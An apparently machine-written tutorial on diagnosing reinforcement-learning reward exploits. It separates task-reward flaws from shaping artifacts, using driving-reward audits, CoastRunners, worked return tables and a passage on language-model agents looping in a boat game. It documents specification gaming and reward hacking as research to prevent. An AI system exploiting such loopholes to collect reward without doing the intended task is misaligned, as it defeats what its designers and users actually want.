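# Diagnosing whether a reward exploit comes from the shaping term or the task reward

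## The task reward, the shaping term and how to separate them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, called the reward. A designer writes a task reward to describe the task, but this often gives the agent too little to learn from. Many designers therefore also reward behaviour that seems likely to lead to success, which is called reward shaping. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards sometimes score highly by doing something nobody wanted, such as circling a goal without ever reaching it. The fault can lie in the shaping term or in the task reward, and each needs a different fix.

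The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a next state $s'$ and receives a reward that depends on all three. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as a single drive or a single game, and its return is the sum of its rewards:

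$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return $G$ is a plain sum of the rewards. Since chance affects most episodes, designers compare policies by expected return, $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over many episodes. The subscript marks the reward, so $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$.

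The task reward, $R$, is the part of the reward meant to define success. It is often sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step and nonzero only at success or failure. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of capturing the king in chess, and notes that sparse rewards are easier to specify accurately but harder to learn from than dense rewards, which give feedback at most steps. With a sparse reward, an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the goal, in which case every episode returns zero.

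The common solution is shaping, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes as a function $F(s, a, s')$ added to the original reward $R$, so that the agent trains on $R + F$. In practice, as *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) describes, $F$ is usually a weighted sum of bonuses and penalties for particular events, and a separate, much sparser task objective is used to evaluate the finished policy.

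How much an agent needs shaping depends on the training set-up. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained simulated cars on a popular shaped reward called Roach and on a simple reward based on the share of the route completed. With 256 samples per update, cars trained on the shaped reward scored 34 points on a standard driving measure, and those trained on the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples, the score for the simple reward rose to 38 and the score for the shaped reward fell to 2.

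The task reward $R$ and the shaping term may both fail to capture what the designer actually wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this problem explicit in a set of small test environments, each with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden "performance function" that scores the behaviour the designers intended. Outside a testbed, the second function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and $R$ is an attempt to write it down.

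An exploit, then, is behaviour that earns high reward and that the designer judges worse than the intended behaviour. To compare the two, the designer needs a reference policy that shows the intended behaviour, taken from a demonstration, a script or a good training run. Write $\pi_x$ for the exploit and $\pi_{ref}$ for the reference. The exploit is a shaping artifact if it wins under the sum and loses under the task reward:

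$$J_{R+F}(\pi_x) > J_{R+F}(\pi_{ref}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi_x) < J_R(\pi_{ref})$$

It reveals a task-reward flaw if the task reward itself scores it at least as high:

$$J_R(\pi_x) \geq J_R(\pi_{ref})$$

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds at each step with a small probability ε and lands on a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.19 per step under the task reward, and one that stays on the stepping stone averages −1. If a designer adds a bonus of 2 for each step on the stepping stone, because it lies on the way to the goal,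 staying averages 1 per step and moving on averages about 0.21. The agent that never reaches the goal now scores higher, which is a shaping artifact caused by a bonus a tenth the size of the goal reward. Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two features of the environment: the agent cannot revisit the goal often, and it can stay on the stepping stone as long as it likes.

Here the designer should change only $F$, because $R$ was right. They can delete the bonus, fade it out during training, or rewrite it as potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

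*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lego-stacking robot whose exploit, by contrast, came from the task reward. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. The height reward was the designers' attempt to describe the finished stack, and a flipped block satisfies it regardless of any shaping rewards for reaching or grasping. The task reward needed further conditions, such as requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

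A designer who mistakes one fault for the other may change the wrong term. Changing $R$ to suppress an exploit caused by shaping spoils a correct statement of the task, which is often also used for evaluation. If the flaw is in $R$ and the designer removes the shaping term instead, the exploit may disappear only because the agent has stopped learning much.

### Sorting the terms of a real reward

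Both definitions assume that somebody has already divided the reward into $R$ and $F$, but working code rarely includes that division. The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is typical. It is a weighted sum of five changes from one time step to the next. Each metre of progress along the shortest route adds 1 point, and each extra km/h of speed adds 0.05. An increase in collision damage from 0 (none) to 1 (total) subtracts 0.00002 points. Moving fully onto the sidewalk subtracts 2 points, as does moving fully into the opposite lane. Nothing in the list identifies which terms define the goal. A designer who waits for the test results before dividing the reward can choose, without quite noticing, the division that gives the more convenient conclusion. The designer therefore has to divide the reward before testing, preferably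 in writing.

A workable rule is to put terms that measure an outcome in $R$ and terms that hint at how to reach one in $F$. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) find similar advice in the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning, and condense it to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

When it is unclear whether a term belongs to the task reward or is shaping, it helps to keep asking why the term matters. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make this a formal step. For a driving agent, "avoid traffic" matters because it saves time, and "avoid tolls" because it saves money. The questions stop at time and money, so trip duration and trip cost go into the reward. Shaping terms are added afterwards, only if the agent still has too little to learn from. Another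 check is to look for a drive that any passenger would call good but that scores badly on the term. A penalty for changing lanes fails this check, because changing lanes may be the safest response to an erratic pedestrian.

Applied to terms that recur in published driving rewards, the rule gives the following.

| Reward term | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision | Outcome | People want to avoid the harm for its own sake |
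| Bonus for reaching the destination | Outcome | It is the purpose of the trip |
| Small penalty at every time step | Outcome | It measures trip duration |
| Penalty for distance from the lane centre | Hint | A good driver moves over to give others room |
| Bonus for overtaking | Hint | Overtaking matters only if it saves time |
| Reward for matching a preset speed | Hint | The preset speed encodes a rule about how to drive |
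| Reward for keeping to the right-hand lane | Depends on the place | Some US states require it by law |
| Reward for progress along the route | Disputed | A partial trip may or may not be worth something |

Many rewards depend on the measure in the last row. Jaeger and colleagues treat route completion as the outcome and build their whole reward on it. Knox and colleagues have reservations. They imagine one car that always stops exactly halfway and another that completes half its trips and never sets out on the rest. Both make the same average progress, but anyone commuting to work would choose the second. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, note that many driving rewards use speed or distance travelled as a stand-in for progress. These cruder measures are easier to classify as hints, because an agent can collect the reward while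 driving away from its destination.

A term can belong in $R$ and still measure its outcome badly, because the rule for separating terms sorts them only by what they are for. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes how the developers of a racing agent wrote rules to penalise collisions that were the agent's fault, modelled on the judgment of human race stewards. Blame for a collision is an outcome, so the penalty belongs in $R$. Yet under every version of the rules they tried, the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty.

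### The audit of nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of scrutiny to published papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They gathered every such paper they could find at top robotics and machine-learning venues and added several from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily chose ten as "focus papers" and tried to reconstruct the complete reward and problem set-up for each, usually by writing to the authors.

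Knox and colleagues judged with confidence that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping. Two more were arguable and four had none. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective, but 13 is a majority even without the arguable cases. Eight of the 13 came from focus papers. None of those eight papers said which part of its reward was the task and which was shaping, or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only one, a study of simulated race driving by Jaritz and colleagues, mentioned a bad effect. Its car kept to the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so missed the best line. Most of the eight did not report return, so a reader cannot tell whether a car that crashes a lot is maximising its reward or failing to.

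The audit used eight sanity checks. Failing any one of the first four checks indicates a definite fault: unsafe shaping, a ranking of trajectories that contradicts human consensus, a tolerance for risk that people would reject, or a loophole that agents can learn. The other four are warnings that cover missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and published descriptions that leave out part of the problem.

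The first step in checking the shaping is to identify the shaping terms, whether or not they do harm. The second is to determine whether the designers followed a method with a known guarantee or have a persuasive argument that the terms are safe.

To check for loopholes, Knox and colleagues recommend estimating the return of a recorded trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, then editing the trajectory as little as possible to remove that behaviour and estimating the return again. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Applied to the summed reward, this test confirms that the agent gains by misbehaving but doesn't identify which term is responsible. Identifying the term requires the same comparison under $R$ alone.

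Their ranking check shows how much then depends on the split between task reward and shaping. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers, and under seven of those nine rewards the crash had the higher return. For the CARLA reward above, on a one-kilometre route, the crash returned 501 and the parked car 0, because 500 metres of progress added 500 points and the penalty for total collision damage was only 0.00002.

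All seven of those rewards contained shaping, and the two that ranked the parked car higher contained none. For CARLA, whether the shaping is at fault depends on how the progress term is classified. If progress counts as a hint, the remaining task reward scores the crash slightly below the parked car, so the shaping is at fault. That task reward also has no term for reaching a destination, which suggests that one needs to be added. If progress counts as an outcome, $R$ itself scores the crash about 500 points higher than the parked car. In that case the collision penalty is far too small, and changing the shaping won't help.

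The two unshaped rewards also misrepresented the task badly. For each, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would earn equal reward. Under the stricter of the two, that rate was about one collision per kilometre, which they put at 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

Knox and colleagues' main advice is to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report the return under each. The true reward should, where possible, match the main metric for judging the finished policy. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved as intended. Knox and colleagues accept this for shaping, which is part of the solution, but they accept changes to the true reward only when watching the agent has changed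 the designer's understanding of the task.

Driving researchers kept summing reward terms after the audit. In training runs with the Roach reward, Jaeger and colleagues found cars that learned to wait at green lights. One term rewarded the car for matching its desired speed, which is zero at a red light. A car stopped at a red light therefore received full reward at every step, and red phases in the simulator are long. The speed term is a hint by the rule above, and waiting completes none of the route, so this looks like a shaping artifact. But in many runs the cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, which suggests that part of the problem was a learner temporarily stuck on a poor policy. The final policies still slowed down when approaching green lights.

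### CoastRunners, where the verdict depends on the task

The best-known reward exploit, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, is also one of the hardest to classify. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% above that of human players and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

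If we take the score as the task, then $R$ is the score, there is no $F$, and circling earns more than finishing under $R$. The flaw is therefore in the task reward. This diagnosis holds only if the designer wanted something other than points. For a researcher who uses the game only to test how well an algorithm maximises a score, circling in the lagoon is a good result and there is no exploit to explain.

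If the task is to finish the race, the reward for hitting targets is a shaping term meant to guide the boat along the course. A boat that circles forever never finishes, so it does worse than a boat that finishes under $R$ but better under $R + F$, which makes the circling a shaping artifact. Krakovna and colleagues cite the case as an example of badly designed shaping. Marklund and colleagues also describe the targets as a way of encouraging the boat to complete laps.

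The second reading, that the targets were shaping, fits the outcome-or-hint rule, since hitting targets is hardly the point of a boat race. The history fits the first reading, that they were a mistaken description of the task, because the targets came with the game and nobody at OpenAI added them to speed up learning. The score was also the only reward the agent had. On either reading, somebody has to write a reward for finishing, which did not exist. The readings differ on whether the targets should then be removed as a mistaken description of the task or could stay in a safer form as shaping.

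Leike and colleagues built a small version of the race that makes the ambiguity easier to see. The boat moves around a ring of cells and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as sailing round the track, but it scores nothing on the hidden performance function, which counts net clockwise laps. Because the observed reward favours neither behaviour, which one appears depends on the learner.

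Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models steer this boat, with prompts that described neither the goal nor the reward. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop, while a version of Qwen3 that reasons before acting completed laps. GPT-5-mini also earned less of the reward the agent observes, with 9.4 points against Qwen3's 24.1. A loop that looks like the CoastRunners exploit can therefore be a failure to collect the available reward.

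### Causes outside the reward

Some behaviour that looks like a reward fault comes from neither term. Simulator bugs are the most visible cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot, meant to learn to walk, that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If the task reward measures distance covered, sliding scores as well under $R$ as walking does, so it looks like a task-reward flaw. The error is in the simulated physics, and correcting it may remove the exploit without any change to the reward.

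Termination rules decide which events end an episode and so stop all further rewards and penalties. In one of the audit's focus papers, on urban driving, the agent loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which ends the episode. Waiting behind an obstacle for more than about ten seconds therefore loses more points than crashing immediately. Neither penalty is absurd alone, but combined with the rule that a collision ends the episode, they create an incentive to crash. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) lists episode termination among the factors that shape the final policy of simulated walking agents, and notes that authors often leave it undocumented. Only one of the ten focus papers in the audit fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

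Time limits cause a subtler error. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state partly from their own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. When an episode stops only because it reached a time limit, the next state still has value, but some code mistakenly treats the stop as a true ending and sets that value to zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the agent should keep bootstrapping at such stops if the real task has no deadline. If the task has one, the agent needs to observe the remaining time. Either mistake distorts what the agent learns under any reward.

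The discount factor changes the objective. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, common settings in the audited papers, a reward one minute away is multiplied by $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.0024. At the start of a one-minute drive, a bonus of 100 for arriving is therefore worth about 0.24, less than a small shaping reward given immediately. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out when they compare trajectories because they consider it part of the learning method and think an episodic task like driving should not have it. But the agent was trained to maximise discounted return, and an exploit can have a higher discounted return than the intended behaviour even when its undiscounted return is lower. The designer therefore has to calculate both returns before attributing the exploit to either term.

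## Scoring the exploit and the intended behaviour under each reward

Shaping artifacts and task-reward flaws are both defined by comparing two policies under two rewards, so the most direct test is to measure each policy's return under each reward. The designer needs a saved copy of the exploiting policy, a reference policy and a simulator, but doesn't have to retrain anything.

Freeze both policies and run each for the same number of episodes from the same starting states, reusing the simulator's random seeds if possible. At every step, log the task reward and the shaping term in separate columns. Then add up each column within each episode and average over the episodes. This gives a task return and a shaping return for each policy. Subtract the reference from the exploit:

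$$\Delta R = J_R(\pi_x) - J_R(\pi_{ref}), \qquad \Delta F = J_F(\pi_x) - J_F(\pi_{ref})$$

Since a return is a sum of rewards, the exploit's advantage under the shaped reward is $\Delta R + \Delta F$. Both columns should come from the same episodes, because otherwise a lucky batch for one column can produce a total that neither policy earned.

### What the signs mean

If $\Delta R$ is negative and $\Delta R + \Delta F$ is positive, the exploit earns less task return than the intended behaviour but enough extra shaping reward to score higher overall, so it is a shaping artifact.

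If $\Delta R$ is positive, the task reward is flawed, whatever the value of $\Delta F$. Deleting the shaping term will not fix this, because the exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour under $R$ alone.

If $\Delta R$ is zero, the task reward is the same for both behaviours, and the shaping term determines which scores higher. For example, suppose a delivery robot's task reward gives 1 for arriving, and its shaping term rewards speed. A robot that rushes and knocks over a lamp gets the same task reward as a careful one, plus a larger speed bonus. By the definition used here, a tie still counts as a task-reward flaw, because $R$ gives the agent no reason to avoid the lamp. Removing the speed bonus would remove the incentive to rush but would not add an incentive to be careful.

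If $\Delta R + \Delta F$ is negative, the agent would have earned more training reward from the intended behaviour than from the exploit. The learner is stuck on a poor policy, and the incentives in the shaped reward don't explain its behaviour.

| Measurement | Verdict | Where to look for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| ΔR < 0 and ΔR + ΔF > 0 | Shaping artifact | The shaping term |
| ΔR > 0 | Task-reward flaw | The task reward |
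| ΔR = 0 and ΔF > 0 | Indifferent task reward, with shaping as tie-breaker | The task reward, if the difference matters |
| ΔR + ΔF < 0 | Stuck learner | The training method |

$\Delta R$ can be positive while $\Delta R + \Delta F$ is negative. In that case the task reward is flawed and the learner is also stuck, so fixing only one problem leaves the other in place.

### A worked example with markers

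This constructed example uses undiscounted returns. An agent has to reach a goal within 200 steps. The task reward gives 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and subtracts 0.01 per step. To guide the agent, the designer placed markers along the way, and the shaping term adds 0.2 each time the agent enters one.

The intended route takes 20 steps and passes 4 markers. The agent can instead step on and off a single marker until time runs out, entering it 100 times. A bug also lets the agent trigger the goal sensor through a wall after 5 steps, without passing any markers.

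| Policy | R | F | R + F | ΔR | ΔF | ΔR + ΔF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended route (reference) | 9.80 | 0.80 | 10.60 | – | – | – |
| Loop | −2.00 | 20.00 | 18.00 | −11.80 | +19.20 | +7.40 |
| Shortcut | 9.95 | 0.00 | 9.95 | +0.15 | −0.80 | −0.65 |

The loop is a shaping artifact. It loses 11.8 points of task return and gains 19.2 points of shaping reward.

The shortcut exploits a flaw in the task reward, because $R$ rewards tripping the sensor and the shortcut does that 15 steps sooner. But the shortcut skips the markers, so it scores 0.65 below the intended route under the shaped reward. The shaping therefore hides the flaw, since an agent that optimises the sum well has no reason to use the shortcut. A designer who sees the loop and deletes the markers fixes the term that caused the loop, but the shortcut then becomes the highest-scoring of the three policies. Any suspicious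 behaviour seen during training is worth scoring, even if the final policy doesn't show it.

### When the learner is stuck

The Optimization Verification test in Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) distinguishes a bad learner from a bad reward. In one example, a helicopter learns to land with its engine off, but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The test scores both landings with the training reward. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward needs work. In the notation used here, the test checks the sign of $\Delta R + \Delta F$. If the reward is bad, also checking $\Delta R$ shows which part is responsible.

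Ng also advises running the test on many errors and counting how often each cause is responsible. The same count can be made over episodes. An agent may gain reward from an exploit when it starts near a marker but fail to find its way when it starts elsewhere, and averaging over all starting states would hide this difference.

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that seemed to get stuck while learning to adjust the settings of a running optimisation algorithm. The paper conjectures that the agent failed to discover more rewarding actions during exploration and became trapped in poor policies. Raising the share of random actions to between 20% and 50% did not solve the problem. The looping boat in Çağatan and Zhao's experiment was a similar case, though it involved no training.

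When a learner is stuck on a poor policy, the reward may still be flawed, because a better optimiser may leave that policy and find an exploit that scores higher than the intended behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel under improved optimisation and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. After fixing the learner, the designer should score its new behaviour too.

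### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues also give a general definition of the disagreement behind a shaping artifact. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Let $R_1$ be the task reward, $R_2$ the shaped reward, $\pi$ the exploit and $\pi'$ the reference policy, and let $J_i$ be the expected return under $R_i$. The exploit is a shaping artifact if $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$. A tie under either reward doesn't count. If no pair of policies satisfies both inequalities, the rewards are unhackable.

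For example, suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 point each for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A substitute reward that gives points only for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it sometimes ties outcomes that the true reward ranks differently but never reverses their order. A substitute that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the true reward scores twice as high.

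Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable pairs are very rare. Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies with "volume", meaning that it contains some policy together with all small variations in its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies has volume, and so does the set of policies within any fixed positive margin of the best return. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only good policies.

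The reason is geometric. A policy's return under a reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, N_\pi(s,a)$$

where $N_\pi(s,a)$ is that number of visits. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward defines an uphill direction in that space. If the policy can change slightly in every direction the environment allows, and the two rewards don't have the same uphill direction, some change goes up under one reward and down under the other.

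This means that almost any shaping term that changes the ranking of policies will reverse the order of some pair of them, so hackability alone is weak evidence about a particular exploit. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair of reward functions does not necessarily lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies whose order is reversed. Comparing $\Delta R$ with $\Delta R + \Delta F$ is more informative because the agent actually learned one of the two policies being compared.

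Skalse and colleagues showed that, with finitely many policies, there are unhackable pairs of rewards in which neither reward is constant and the two rank the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the corrected theorem doesn't cover comparisons between just two policies. In those comparisons, the two rewards agree, contradict each other, or include a tie, which is why the table of verdicts can be so short.

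The definition is symmetric, so a person still has to decide which behaviour is better before anyone can say which reward is wrong. The shortcut in the marker example also makes $R$ and $R + F$ hackable, since $R$ scores it above the intended route and $R + F$ scores it below, but in this case the shaped reward has the order right.

### From two policies to the best ones

The same comparison can measure how much damage shaping does when the agent optimises well. Let $\pi^*_{R+F}$ be the best policy under the shaped reward and $\pi^*_R$ the best under the task reward. The task return lost to shaping is

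$$L = J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{R+F})$$

It is zero when the best policy under the shaped reward is also best for the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same comparison to define a reward as misspecified when its best policy earns less than the maximum true return.

Among the three policies in the marker example, the loop is best under $R + F$ and the shortcut is best under $R$, so the loss is 9.95 − (−2), or 11.95. An agent that can observe the time remaining can do better than the loop. If the marker is next to the start, the agent can step on and off it for 180 steps and then take the intended route, arriving on step 200. This earns 8 points of task return and 18.8 of shaping reward, for a total of 26.8. It is still a shaping artifact, but its task return is only 1.8 points lower than that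 of going straight to the goal. The agent also succeeds in every episode, so a designer who tracks only the success rate would miss the delay.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured the task return lost in several simulated environments where they knew the true reward. In each, they trained one policy on a flawed substitute, called a proxy, and another on the true reward, and they also scored a reference policy. In the traffic environment, the proxy was average speed, and autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small tomato-watering world, the proxy gave extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered.

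The table gives median true returns over five training runs. The units differ between rows.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 56.45 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 26.92 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 555.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 6.19 |

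In every row, the policy trained on the proxy did worse than the reference, which is Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion for reward hacking. The tomato world is closest to the shaping problem, because its proxy is the true reward plus something extra. It also shows why a trained policy only approximates the best one. Training on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference behaviour produced a true return of 9.17, higher than training on the true reward itself. The loss in that row is therefore at least 6.82. Finding the best policy under $R$ alone is a separate test.

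One can also compare the two rewards without training any policies. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that are zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically. These distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the upper bound covers the loss under one reward when an arbitrary starting policy is improved according to the other. A large distance means that the shaping could do serious harm somewhere, but it can't show that the exploit at hand is an example.

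Any measure of lost task return also assumes that $R$ is right. In the marker example, the loss of 11.95 is measured against the shortcut, even though the agent was not meant to trip a sensor through a wall. If the best policy under $R$ is itself an exploit, the intended route is the better benchmark.

### Choosing the reference policy

The designer must judge the reference better than the exploit, but it doesn't have to be optimal. Ng's helicopter test similarly requires only that the pilot fly better than the machine. The reference should also complete the task. Suppose a demonstrator in the marker task passes all four markers, then gets lost and runs out of time. That demonstration has a task return of −2, the same as the loop. $\Delta R$ is then zero, and a clear shaping artifact looks like a task reward that doesn't distinguish the exploit from the intended behaviour.

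This problem is common with sparse rewards, which may give all failures the same score. A designer who has only failed demonstrations could write a short script that completes the task from a few easy starting states, and compare the policies only from those states. If even that is too hard, the minimally edited trajectory that Knox and colleagues recommend can serve as the reference. The edit has to be physically possible, or the intended behaviour will be given a return that no policy could achieve.

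Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used reference policies that imitated real pandemic measures, a few expert insulin treatments and human driving. For the tomato world, they trained a policy to water only some of the plants. They wanted to repair a reward by asking which of two trajectories was better, and even a randomly initialised reference worked for this. A random policy can provide useful contrasts for learning a reward, as a good exploit-free policy can, but it is less useful for diagnosis because an exploit that beats it under $R$ may only show that random behaviour is bad.

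An earlier checkpoint from the same training run is often a convenient source of the intended behaviour. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which the true and proxy returns rise together until the true return suddenly collapses. A policy saved before the collapse has the same inputs and controls as the exploiting policy, which avoids the differences a human demonstrator would introduce. Someone should still watch the saved policy run, since it may already show a milder form of the exploit.

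Comparing the exploit with more than one reference can reveal problems that a single comparison would miss. If the intended behaviour includes both a fast route and a cautious one, and $\Delta R$ is negative against one and positive against the other, the task reward may have the wrong trade-off between speed and caution.

### How many episodes to run

If the environment and both policies are deterministic and the start state is fixed, one episode of each behaviour is enough. Otherwise $\Delta R$ and $\Delta F$ are estimates, and the designer needs to know how large their sampling error could be.

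If episode $i$ of the exploit and episode $i$ of the reference share a starting state and random seed, let $d_i$ be the difference between their task returns. The average of the $d_i$ estimates $\Delta R$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The shaped returns need the same calculation. Pairing helps when a difficult start lowers both returns, because taking the difference removes most of that effect.

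The number of episodes needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the intended route and the shortcut each fail in 2% of episodes, independently, and a failure leaves the agent wandering until time runs out. The expected gap in task return between them is then about 0.147, while a single failure lowers the return by nearly 12 points. The gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,000 episodes of each policy. The loop's deficit of almost 12 points would be obvious after a few episodes.

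Designers often check the results every few episodes and stop once the difference seems convincing, which makes an ordinary significance test produce too many false alarms. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes STEP, a sequential test for robot policies that adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures richer than success or failure, which suits a task reward that also counts time or damage.

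The scoring episodes should be new, because designers often notice an exploit through one episode with an unusually high score, and that episode is likely to overstate what the policy usually earns. If the estimate of $\Delta R$ remains close to zero after many episodes, the task reward barely distinguishes the two behaviours. That may be reason enough to revise the task reward.

### Discounting and time limits

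More episodes won't help if the returns are calculated under the wrong rules, such as the wrong discount factor. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a minimal example of how the discount factor can change which behaviour is best. From one state, an agent can repeat a left loop that gives a reward of 1 and then 0, or a right loop that gives 0 and then 2. Each pass is worth 1 on the left and $2\gamma$ on the right, so the left loop is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and the right loop is better when it is above.

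The marker example is just as sensitive to the discount factor. If the intended route reaches its markers on steps 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the loop enters its marker on every odd step, a discount factor of 0.99 reverses the whole ranking under the shaped reward.

| Policy | R + F, undiscounted | R + F, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 18.00 | 7.84 |
| Intended route | 10.60 | 8.81 |
| Shortcut | 9.95 | 9.56 |

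The loop collects its reward over 200 steps, so discounting removes more than half of it. $\Delta R + \Delta F$ for the loop falls from +7.4 to −0.97, and the diagnosis changes from a shaping artifact to a stuck learner. The shortcut benefits from arriving early and now beats the intended route under both rewards, so the markers no longer hide the flaw in $R$.

Knox distinguishes two discount factors that share a symbol. The problem's discount factor determines how to score a finished policy, while the learning algorithm's is a setting, usually lower, that makes training more stable. This suggests using the problem's discount factor to compute $\Delta R$, which shows whether the exploit is worse at the task, and the algorithm's to compute $\Delta R + \Delta F$, which shows what the agent had an incentive to do.

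The time limit matters for the same reason. Without discounting, the loop earns a net 0.09 points per step, so it needs 118 steps to overtake the intended route's 10.6 points. With a 100-step limit, it would earn only 9, and the designer would conclude that the learner was stuck. Shortening evaluation episodes to save computing time can therefore hide a shaping artifact that the longer training episodes created.

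The diagnosis can change again depending on how the algorithm handles the cutoff. If it keeps bootstrapping there, it estimates the loop's value as if the episode continued forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that value is 9.05, slightly more than the intended route's 8.81, so the loop is again a shaping artifact relative to that route. To explain what the agent learned, the designer has to add the estimated value of rewards after the cutoff to the logged rewards, or run evaluation episodes long enough that the discounted remainder is negligible.

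Reward clipping cuts off values outside a fixed range before the algorithm uses them. In Knox's example, a collision earns −1,000,000 and reaching the destination earns +1. Clipping to between −1 and 1 makes these rewards the same size, so an agent may accept collisions that the written reward would strongly discourage. The designer should calculate $\Delta R$ from the task reward as written and the shaped gap from the clipped values that the algorithm received. If the task and shaping rewards are added before clipping, the designer has to measure the shaped gap directly, because it no longer equals $\Delta R + \Delta F$.

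## Checking whether the shaping term can change the best policy

Scoring an exploit against a reference compares only those two policies. If the designer knows how the code computes $F$, a mathematical check can cover every policy at once, without any training. The designer checks whether $F$ is potential-based, meaning that some function $\Phi$ assigns each state a number, called its potential, such that every possible step satisfies

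$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

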